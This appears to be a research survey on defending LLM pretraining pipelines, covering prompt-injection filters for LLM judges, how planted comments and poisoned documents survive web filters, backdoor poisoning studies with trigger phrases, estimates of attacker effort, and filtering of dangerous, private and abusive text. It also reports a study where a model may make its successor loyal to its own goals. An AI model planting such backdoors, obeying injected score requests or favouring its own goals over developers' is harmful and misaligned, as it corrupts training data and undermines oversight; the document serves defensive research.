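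With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CommandSans reduced attack success from 34.7% to 5.8%, and when there was no attack, the assistant completed slightly more tasks than it did without the defence. By contrast, a detector that stopped the assistant whenever it suspected an attack cut completed tasks from 69% to 7%. Human experts who tried to beat CommandSans in an email test succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% without the defence. Some experts broke up words with punctuation, which a retrained version could handle. One disguised the instruction as a compliance rule, and the researchers regard this kind of rewording as a remaining weakness.

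CommandSans is a poor fit for chat datasets because it learned to delete ordinary requests to an AI, so it could remove the user's half of every conversation. It is better suited to web pages, where few sentences are legitimately addressed to an AI.

Using either filter as a detector is safer than training on its output. The team compares the output with the original and quarantines the record if anything is missing. A program can also check that the filter only deleted text, by confirming that the remaining characters appear in the original in the same order. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes added text, inventing an ending after removing an attack. For JSON, Wang and colleagues filter each field separately, because filtering the whole record can break its syntax.

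### How far these results carry over

There appears to be no published test of planted instructions against a pipeline that prepares training data. The rewriting experiment by Graf and colleagues comes closest, but its planted text contained no instructions for the rewriter. Most of the figures for separation, detection and filtering come from assistants and agents in use, where a successful attack might make the system send an email or reveal private information.

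A judge that can only return a score can do much less damage, but it may be easier to mislead. A request for a 5 is closer to the judge's normal task than a request to reveal a password is to an email assistant's, and some of the attacks that got past DataFilter resembled part of the task. The author of a web page usually can't see the judge's score, which makes it harder to improve an attack by trial and error. Not seeing the score is less of an obstacle if the team uses a public model, because the attacker can practise on a copy.

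Measures of an assistant's usefulness, such as the share of tasks it completes, also don't show how many good manuals or conversations a filter would remove. A team can measure this by running the filter on a sample of its own records that contains plenty of legitimate instructions. It can then add a harmless request for a high score to copies of those records and see how often the judge's rating changes.

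## How well web-text filters stop planted content

Quality filters that need less compute discard most crawled pages before they reach an LLM judge. These filters also discard most planted text, but mainly because they discard most text of any kind.

### The standard filters

Existing pipelines for Common Crawl have largely the same core design, according to *FLUX* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline. The order of the steps varies a little. The pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes near-duplicates before applying most of its rules, while *Olmo 3* does so afterwards. The table lists the usual steps and the share of Olmo 3's original 252.6 billion pages that each step removed.

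| Step | Target | Pages removed for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | markup, menus and other page furniture | none (it turns pages into plain text) |
| Address blocklist | spam and adult sites | 0.9% |
| Length rules | nearly empty or extremely long pages | 40.4% |
| Symbol rules | pages with too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% |
| Repetition rules | pages that repeat the same text | 12.5% |
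| Language identification | pages in other languages | 2.5% |
| Duplicate removal | copies and near-copies | three-quarters of the pages still left |
| Quality classifier | text unlike a set of good examples | the lowest-ranked pages |

None of these steps was designed to catch an adversary, though the blocklist comes closest. The blocklist in *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German language model for phones, covers malware, phishing and fake news as well as adult sites and advertising. But a blocklist only excludes addresses with a bad reputation, so it would miss a comment planted on a reputable gardening blog.

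The rules on length, symbols and repetition are meant to remove junk such as error pages and lists of links. To be included in the German model's training data, a page needs a minimum number of words, a plausible average word length and enough common words such as "and" or "the". Any fluent paragraph meets these conditions, whether or not it is true.

Duplicate removal hinders an attacker who publishes the same page many times. The Olmo 3 team removed exact copies, then near-copies, and finally any passage of 500 bytes or more that had already appeared elsewhere. Duplicate removal is much less effective when the attacker words every copy differently.

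The good examples used to train Olmo 3's quality classifier were mostly chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from Reddit, and the bad ones were ordinary web pages. A confident false answer resembles the good examples about as much as a true one does. A high score can also increase a page's influence, because the team repeated some of the best-rated text up to seven times.

### Form and content

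In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on text generated by software that people wrote to protest against AI crawlers. One service, Poison Fountain, generates documentation, news and computer code with deliberate errors. Other tools, known as tarpits, trap a crawler in an endless series of machine-generated pages. The researchers rebuilt the pipelines behind three public web corpora and measured how much of each kind of text passed the filters.

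| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's pipeline removed 87% of the Poison Fountain text. A single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, caused 97% of those removals. But the same rule removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation, because such documentation is full of numbers and symbols.

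The results for code were worse. StarCoder2's pipeline, which prepares source code for training, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers had found errors in 66.5% of a sample of the Poison Fountain code, and the share was almost as high, at 65.2%, among the files that survived filtering.

Learned classifiers did no better than hand-written rules. DCLM's quality classifier passed 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text but only 11.2% of genuine English pages from the raw crawl. Zhang and colleagues also ran three published poisoning datasets through the filters, along with clean versions of the same records. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poisoned version's rate was sometimes higher.

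### How few poisoned documents are enough

A filter that stops 99% of planted pages is good enough only if the remaining 1% are too few to poison the model. Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test the assumption. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Each size trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents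 at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

The planted text was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

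With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model's training set had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's, but this made no clear difference. For comparison, 0.1% of the largest training set would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

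The pattern held for two other behaviours. In one experiment, the researchers resumed the training of a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, not on their share of the data. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to learn the German behaviour, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The figure of 250 is therefore an upper estimate for one easy behaviour, and another behaviour or training method may need fewer examples or many more.

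Olmo 3 trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens, about 23 times the largest dataset in these experiments, so applying the result to current models is an extrapolation. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. Training the models to answer German questions in English weakened it much faster, almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But that training targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted may not include anything like it. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic sequence of later training.

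The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set. On the open web, an attacker would have to get each document past the filters.

### From a planted comment to the corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated how often that would happen for text in the comment section of someone else's page. Their method, HalfLife, splits the route into stages and multiplies the probabilities:

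P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, working on their own copies of those pages rather than on the real websites. They then ran the copies through the extraction tool and public filters used for Olmo 3. The last column of the table applies their rates to a million crawled pages.

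| Stage | Share that continues | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Text extraction | 71.9% | 24,446 |
| Blocklist, length, symbol and repetition rules | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| English filters | 40.4% | 2,844 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The first row is a fact about the web, since no filter has acted yet. The three filter stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The whole chain gives 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but its stage figures multiply to 0.13%.)

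An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus would therefore need about 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues also allow for lower rates and estimate between 100,000 and a million attempts, which they consider achievable with automation.

The figure of 190,000 counts pages chosen at random, and 96.6% of those have no comments, so only about 6,300 would have them. However, many pages with comments don't accept them from strangers. In a larger sample, only about 23% had a form that worked without an account, and a saved copy of a page doesn't show what spam protection the site uses. The estimate is good enough to show that the filters don't make such an attack impossible, but not to show what one would cost.

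#### What the filters respond to

Pages with their original comments passed the three filter stages 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. As a detector of planted comments, the filters have high recall (94.5%) but also a very high false positive rate (92.8%), because they remove pages at nearly the same rate whether or not their comments were planted.

Even a filter that discards pages at random gives some protection if the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. If it discarded nine pages in ten, an attacker would have to plant about ten times as many to get the same number through. Developers wouldn't choose such a filter as a security measure, though, because they would also lose nine-tenths of their data.

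Graf and colleagues also found that repeatedly revising planted comments made no significant difference to whether they survived filtering, probably because the filters score the whole page and the comment is a small part of it. An attacker who controls the whole page has much more influence. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the format of a tarpit's pages, the share surviving FineWeb's pipeline ranged from 0% to 92%.

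### Advertisements that never arrive

Outsiders can add text to a web page through advertisements as well as comments. Graf and colleagues found that programmatic advertisements, which an automated auction selects as the page loads, are a less effective way to get planted text into a corpus than comments are.

Common Crawl saves pages without running their scripts, so the auction that fills advertising slots never takes place. Of more than a million slots on 330,567 saved pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, about three-quarters of the slots held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% added text to the page, but a manual check found only automatic topic suggestions and stray pieces of code, none of it written by advertisers.

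This protection is a side effect of how browsers isolate advertisements, not the result of any filter. It doesn't extend to sponsored articles and other advertising that a publisher puts directly into the page, which the study excluded.

### Rewriting as a filter

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose. In the test by Graf and colleagues described earlier, rewriting removed almost all strange strings but kept about two-thirds of planted claims.

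In the same test, the researchers also planted documents for a backdoor attack, pairing harmful answers with an unusual trigger word. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70.0% of the documents, but the trigger word in only 6.7%. A document that has lost the trigger can't teach the model to connect that word with the harmful behaviour. An attacker who needed 250 intact documents after rewriting would have to get about 3,700 past the earlier filters, compared with about 380 for a plain claim, which needs no trigger.

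The trigger in this test was a meaningless string, which a model asked for encyclopedic English is likely to drop. The gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues would probably rarely survive, since it depends on both an odd trigger and random text. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive much more often, but this test doesn't cover that case.

Rewriting protects the corpus only if the new version replaces the original. A team that keeps the originals and adds rewritten pages to get more training text retains all the planted material and adds a second copy of its claims. Rewriting also requires a language model to process every page, which brings back the risk of prompt injection. The protection makes sense as an extra benefit for a team that already rewrites its text for quality, but introducing rewriting only for protection would be an expensive way to remove gibberish.

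### Whether later training removes the effect

Planted text that reaches the corpus may still fail to influence the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data containing claims that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often each model preferred the favoured company in new comparisons.

When 0.1% of the training tokens were planted, the preference rose by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After ordinary instruction training on clean data, 7.4 points of that shift (40%) remained in the smallest model and 2.6 points (14%) in the largest. This is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than either. But the test used only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies, so a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from noise.

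Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend, with planted behaviour appearing more often in larger models. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer. The planted behaviour was a harmful action in response to a trigger. After all the clean training, the largest model took that action at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. A second, rarer kind of trigger worked in at most 10.5% of cases, but it also worked more often in larger models.

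The two studies covered overlapping ranges of sizes, so size alone can't explain why they disagree. The most likely explanation is that they examined different kinds of behaviour. Instruction training gives a model plenty of practice in answering ordinary questions, which may make it more even-handed about companies. A behaviour that needs a trigger never appears during clean training, so the training doesn't correct it. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

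The amount of poison also differs, since a rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, far more than in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. However, Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier amount, and the attack on the largest model still sometimes succeeded. They put their poison directly into FineWeb's finished corpus, so the result doesn't show how much would have passed the filters. It does mean that a data team shouldn't relax its filters in the hope that later training will remove the poison's effects. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones on standard benchmarks.

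### Measuring survival stage by stage

Comments and advertisements look like similar risks on paper, and only a test of each stage showed that one gets through and the other doesn't. A team can run the same kind of test on its own pipeline:

1. Copy a sample of crawled pages to a separate location.
2. In half of the copies, replace a passage that a stranger could have written, such as a comment or a review, with a harmless one about an invented flower.
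3. Run all the copies through the full pipeline and count the survivors of both kinds after every stage.
4. Delete the copies so that the flower doesn't end up in the corpus.

The invented name should look like a normal word. If it is a string of symbols, a filter may reject the name, and the team will wrongly conclude that the filter can stop planted comments. The unchanged pages are just as important, because without them Graf and colleagues could have made the true but very misleading claim that the filters stop 94.5% of planted comments.

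The sample has to be fairly large. If 1,000 pages of each kind entered the filter stages, about 55 marked pages and 72 unchanged ones would survive at the rates above, and a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Around 3,000 of each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

Published rates are a poor substitute for testing one's own pipeline, because pipelines differ so much. The same Poison Fountain text had a survival rate of 0.1% in one pipeline and 50.8% in another. Changes within a pipeline can also affect survival, so a team that switches to a crawler that runs scripts, for example, needs to repeat the test for advertisements and late-loading comments.

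There is some evidence that these simulations match real filtering. Zhang and colleagues searched the released FineWeb corpus for pages from a known tarpit. Common Crawl had captured 36 of them in the two snapshots they searched. Their rebuilt pipeline kept 3.0% of the tarpit's archived pages, so about one of the 36 should have survived, and they found one among more than 443 million documents. One page is weak evidence for a rate, but it shows that such text can reach a published training corpus.

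### Filters for passages instead of pages

A comment of 37 words makes up less than 4% of a 1,000-word page. Even if every word in it were nonsense, it would barely change the page's overall share of real words, so a rule based on that share would give almost the same result. A filter is more likely to catch the comment if it examines it separately. Graf and colleagues propose three ways to do this but did not test them.

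The simplest defence is to recognise comments during text extraction, then drop them or filter them by stricter rules. This is fairly easy because 85% of the sampled pages with comments use the same publishing software, WordPress. If extraction removed 95% of the comments that now get through, the number of attempts an attacker needs to plant 250 poisoned documents would rise from about 190,000 to 3.7 million. The drawback is that comments contain useful text. Dropping the comments under a recipe loses little, but users' posts are the whole content of a forum or question-and-answer site, so those sites would need separate checks.

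A team could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. That would reduce the influence of many legitimate small blogs, so open posting is a better reason to inspect a page more closely than to remove it.

The third proposal is to compare snapshots of the same page and flag comments that are missing from the earlier snapshot. Most new comments are harmless, but the comparison narrows down what to examine. It has to run before duplicate removal, because the Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only the most recent of several near-identical pages. This removes the older versions needed for the comparison and keeps the one most likely to contain a new comment.

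Filters can also look for the same message on many unrelated sites. Olmo 3 similarly removes repeated passages, but only those of at least 500 bytes, which is more than twice the length of a typical comment in the experiment. A lower minimum, applied only to comments, would catch short copies. It would also catch thousands of harmless comments such as "thanks for sharing this recipe", but losing those would matter little. Rewording the message defeats this method. In 2,000 outputs from Poison Fountain, every fabrication that human reviewers confirmed appeared only once.

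Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether a passage is correct, which would address the real problem, but their results show how hard this is. One simple test for code is whether the libraries it imports exist. Only 3.0% of Poison Fountain's imports failed this test, compared with 10.0% in a curated collection of real code, so the test would mostly flag legitimate code. Zhang and colleagues also asked six language models to find the errors that human reviewers had found. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.57 against the reviewers, who scored 0.92 against one another. Stronger models may do better, but at a higher cost per page.

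Blocklists of web addresses could stop more planted content with very little effort. Reddit users had openly shared the addresses of three sources whose poisoned or tarpit pages turned up in Common Crawl. A team that follows such discussions can block these sites whatever their pages contain, but it would still miss sites that are not disclosed there. Zhang and colleagues also found thousands of archived documents from two sites run by the developer of another tarpit, and none of the Reddit posts they collected had disclosed those addresses.

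Passage filters make more decisions than page filters, so they have more chances to raise a false alarm. With 20 passages on a page and a false positive rate of 1% per passage, about 18% of good pages would have at least one passage wrongly flagged. Deleting only the flagged passage limits the loss to about 1% of the text, but it can leave a reply without the comment it answers, so removing the whole thread is often better.

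## Removing dangerous, private or abusive text

Web pages contain plenty of unwanted text that nobody planted to influence a model, such as weapons research, home addresses and racist abuse. Developers can describe this text in advance, but they can't do the same for text planted by an unknown attacker. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining corpus, and they plan separate filters for individual harms. Such filters work only as well as their descriptions match the text, and a card number is much easier to describe accurately than an insult.

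### Dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering can stop a model from learning facts relevant to biological weapons. They measured this with WMDP, a public benchmark whose biology questions cover related but fairly harmless facts. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks.
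2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The program removes those that score above a threshold.

The term list cleared 91.6% of the pretraining documents, so only the remaining 8.4% needed to go through the classifier. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs.

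The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion tokens of better text in a final stage. For one model, they removed every document the term list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the final stage. For another, they added the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%.

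A model can do well on WMDP without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%. To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on general knowledge and common sense barely changed.

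#### Fine-tuning and prompts

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject.

That is still not much training, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that it would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Getting the text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 to create the WMDP datasets and questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

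Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. The removed data is easy to get, and a public database records which sequences come from viruses, so a filter can identify them almost perfectly. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, but their other predictions were nearly unchanged. The effect grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. Predictions about mutations became much worse for retroviruses but hardly changed for the influenza family. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost about $80 at most, even for the largest model.

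*DETER* (2026) describes a method for suppressing what a model learns about a subject during pretraining, to make that knowledge harder to add later. It also cites evidence that stronger attacks can make a safeguard much less durable than earlier tests suggested, so 10,000 steps may be an overestimate too.

Filtering gives no protection when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and supplied the abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a later training step that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented them from doing so. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also put the answer in the prompt. The researchers note that someone who can find the right document can also read it, which limits how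 much the model helps.

#### Anthropic's experiment

The AI company Anthropic tried a similar filter on its own pretraining data, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above chance:

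(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on harmless subjects did not fall significantly. The result is encouraging but modest, partly because the unfiltered model had little knowledge to remove. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would undo the effect of filtering.

A team needs to test its classifier on labelled documents from its own corpus, because good results on artificial documents may not carry over. In the researchers' tests on artificial documents, a large model that followed written instructions did best, with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. But when they used the large model to double-check the small one's decisions on the real corpus, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial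 ones.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A travel article may contain one paragraph about malaria tablets. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, while a token filter can remove just the medical words and keep the rest.

Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, which had at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have measurable dangerous skills. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. The researchers then either left the medical tokens in place but did not train the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder.

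The placeholder method was the more effective of the two. An unfiltered model could match the largest model trained this way at predicting medical text with only 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but not in more distant subjects.

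Token filtering was also harder to undo. In the largest model, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token filtering as after a leading method of suppressing knowledge once pretraining is complete. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies differ in model size, subject and the method they compared filtering with, so neither ratio is a safe guide to another project.

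One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. A model trained on data with tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

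When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in labelling errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate by catching more medical text, but it also removes more harmless text, so the model needs more training to make up for the loss.

### Text about AI

Filtering a subject out of the training data can change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) examined whether stories and articles about misbehaving AI make a model more likely to misbehave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

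The researchers used a word list to remove most text about AI, which was 9.3% of the pretraining data. They also tried adding artificial documents in which an AI faces a hard choice and acts well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data and covered only the first group of scenarios below.

| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
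|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, possibly because the filtered model had read almost nothing about how an AI should act in such situations. Doing both worked about as well as adding alone. The advantage lasted through later training on conversations and preferences. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with added examples. The additions lowered average scores on ordinary benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

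Choosing between two written options is a simple test, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per dataset. Still, the results suggest that a team shouldn't expect much from deleting text about AI, especially because innocent-looking text can also pass on unwanted traits.

### Private details with a fixed form

Some private information is easy to describe exactly. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, calculated from the others. To test a number, a program doubles every second digit, starting with the one to the left of the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the total for a valid number is a multiple of 10.

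The card number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers use for testing, passes the Luhn check. Doubling every second digit, starting with the 4, gives an 8 and seven twos, which add up to 22. The other eight ones bring the total to 30, and the number passes because 30 is a multiple of 10. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this test, so it removes about 90% of the false alarms caused by order numbers and serial numbers. It also rejects card numbers that someone has mistyped or partly hidden. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, therefore built a detector that flags any number the text presents as a card number, and they leave the arithmetic to a later step. (PII stands for personally identifiable information.)

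Email addresses have no check digit, but few other strings look like them. Hsu and Berlin compared their detector with three others. For each type of information, they set every detector to raise false alarms in at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. All four found at least 98% of the email addresses in two benchmarks. IP addresses are just as regular, yet two of the detectors missed 28% and 35% of them, mostly because they were inside longer web addresses.

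### Names and other details without a fixed form

A name can also be an ordinary word. In the birdwatching club's notes, "Robin left at noon" could describe a member or a bird. *Entity recognition* uses a model to label each token as part of a name, an address or another type of detail, based on the surrounding words.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model that removes eight types of private information from text, including passwords. OpenAI reports 94% precision and 98% recall on a benchmark of artificial text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 other benchmarks and mostly found much lower figures.

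| English text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 46% | 84% |
| Finance | 64% | 49% |
| Medical questions | 32% | 82% |
| Legal questions | 31% | 81% |

Uppala counted a detection as correct only if it started and ended at exactly the right character, so some of these errors are near misses. Even so, average F1 varied widely by type of information, from 78% for email addresses and 76% for phone numbers to 49% for postal addresses and 40% for people's names. It varied even more by language. In a test on encyclopedic and news text, F1 for names was 40% in English, 4% in Persian and 3% in Ukrainian. A team that relied on this tool for a multilingual crawl would leave most Ukrainian names in the data.

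Other detectors have similar trouble. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its own model had the highest recall of the systems it compares, at 72% on legal text and 68% on medical text. On *PIIBench* (2026), which combines many public datasets, the best of eight ready-made detectors was Presidio, a popular open-source tool that recognises many details by their patterns. Its F1 was only 14%. On another benchmark, *REDACT* (2026), Presidio caught only 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

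Some of the disagreement is about what counts as private information. Hsu and Berlin scored the same detector output against two sets of labels for social security numbers. Recall was 92% with their own labels and 24% with the benchmark's original ones. The original labels often counted a string as an identifier even when nothing in the sentence showed what it was. For example, the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" was labelled a passport number.

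A published score is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a team's own data. Labelling some of that data helps the team both test a detector and train one. In Uppala's tests, a standard language model outperformed Privacy Filter on general English text after fine-tuning on about 500 examples, and on medical text after about 1,000. More examples may be needed in practice, because Uppala accepted partial matches from the fine-tuned model but required exact ones from Privacy Filter.

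After a detector finds private details, the team has to choose what to do with them. Replacing a name with a label such as "person" keeps the rest of the sentence usable for training. But false alarms can damage technical text. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) say in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* that the model may mistake hashes and sample passwords for real secrets, and they warn against treating its output as anonymous.

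### A person without a name

Suppose the birdwatching club's newsletter contains this passage:

> The woman who runs the island's only lighthouse won the national chess title at fourteen. She told us over supper that she is leaving her husband.

A passage about an island's chess champion can identify her even if it contains no name, number or address. A detector for those details would find nothing to mask, but everyone on the island would know who she is, and a stranger could find out from a list of chess champions.

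Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that no filter can identify private information in every case, because whether information is private depends on who shares it, with whom and for what purpose. A woman who tells her friends something over supper has not agreed to share it with the readers of a newsletter, but a filter cannot distinguish the two cases if the words are the same. They make a similar objection to differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much any one record can affect a model. Information about one person may be spread over many other people's messages, so it is unclear what the protected record should be. They conclude that developers should train on text that people wrote for the public.

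Later work has mostly narrowed the question. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, treat information as private if a public language model doesn't already know it. They measure how surprising a short run of n tokens is to such a model:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the public model gives to each token. If L reaches a threshold, the new model isn't trained to predict those tokens, though they stay in the text as context.

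One test of the method used artificial computer code containing account numbers, usernames and similar secrets, each of which appeared in 100 conversations. After ordinary fine-tuning, an attacker who knew the first three-quarters of a secret could recover the rest for 66.3% of the secrets. With the strictest masking, the recovery rate fell to 2.3%. Privacy Filter made little difference in this test. The method also works on clues that aren't secrets. Programmers' habits, such as adding unnecessary brackets, can reveal who wrote a piece of code. With masking, the share of tasks in which the model copied such a habit fell from 23.6% to 1.3%.

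This answers part of the objection, because the method needs no list of private things. But it is best at finding random-looking strings, and the passage about the lighthouse keeper is made of ordinary words. On *PIIBench*, which covers personal information more broadly, it had an F1 of 29%, compared with 79% for a detector fine-tuned on the task. The definition is also open to dispute. If someone leaks a letter and thousands of sites copy it, a public model may have memorised it, but by the standard of Brown and colleagues the letter is still private, because its author never agreed to publish it.

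Hsu and Berlin's detector flags a company's phone number as well as a person's, leaving each user to judge which to remove. Privacy Filter is designed to flag only private details, and changing its policy requires more fine-tuning. Neither approach would help the lighthouse keeper. Brown and colleagues' argument is strongest for stored chatbot conversations, which people usually write for a single reader. Asking permission to use these conversations, or leaving them out, protects people better than any detector.

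### Abusive text and word lists

Abusive text has no fixed form and uses mostly the same words as harmless text. A filter that blocks a list of sexual slang would reject a birdwatching club's records of blue tits and shags, and would miss an insult made up of polite words.

The best-known example of the damage is C4, a web corpus that Google built in 2019. Its filter dropped every page that contained even one word from a public list of obscene terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into groups by topic, and only 31% were in groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered subjects such as medicine and law. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% of pages in Hispanic-aligned English and about 6% of pages in White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also especially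 likely to be removed.

Requiring more than one match reduces false positives but doesn't eliminate them. *Deep Ignorance* required two matches from its term list before flagging a document, yet the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues added in the final training stage cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. Those terms were scientific. A list of insults could easily do worse, because many insults also have innocent meanings.

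A classifier that reads the whole sentence makes fewer of these mistakes, but it still has to distinguish abusive text from harmless text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harmfulness depends on context, and that cultural bias and the many languages of the web make it harder to judge. For example, a history book may quote a racist speech to condemn it, and a support group may quote the insults its members have received.

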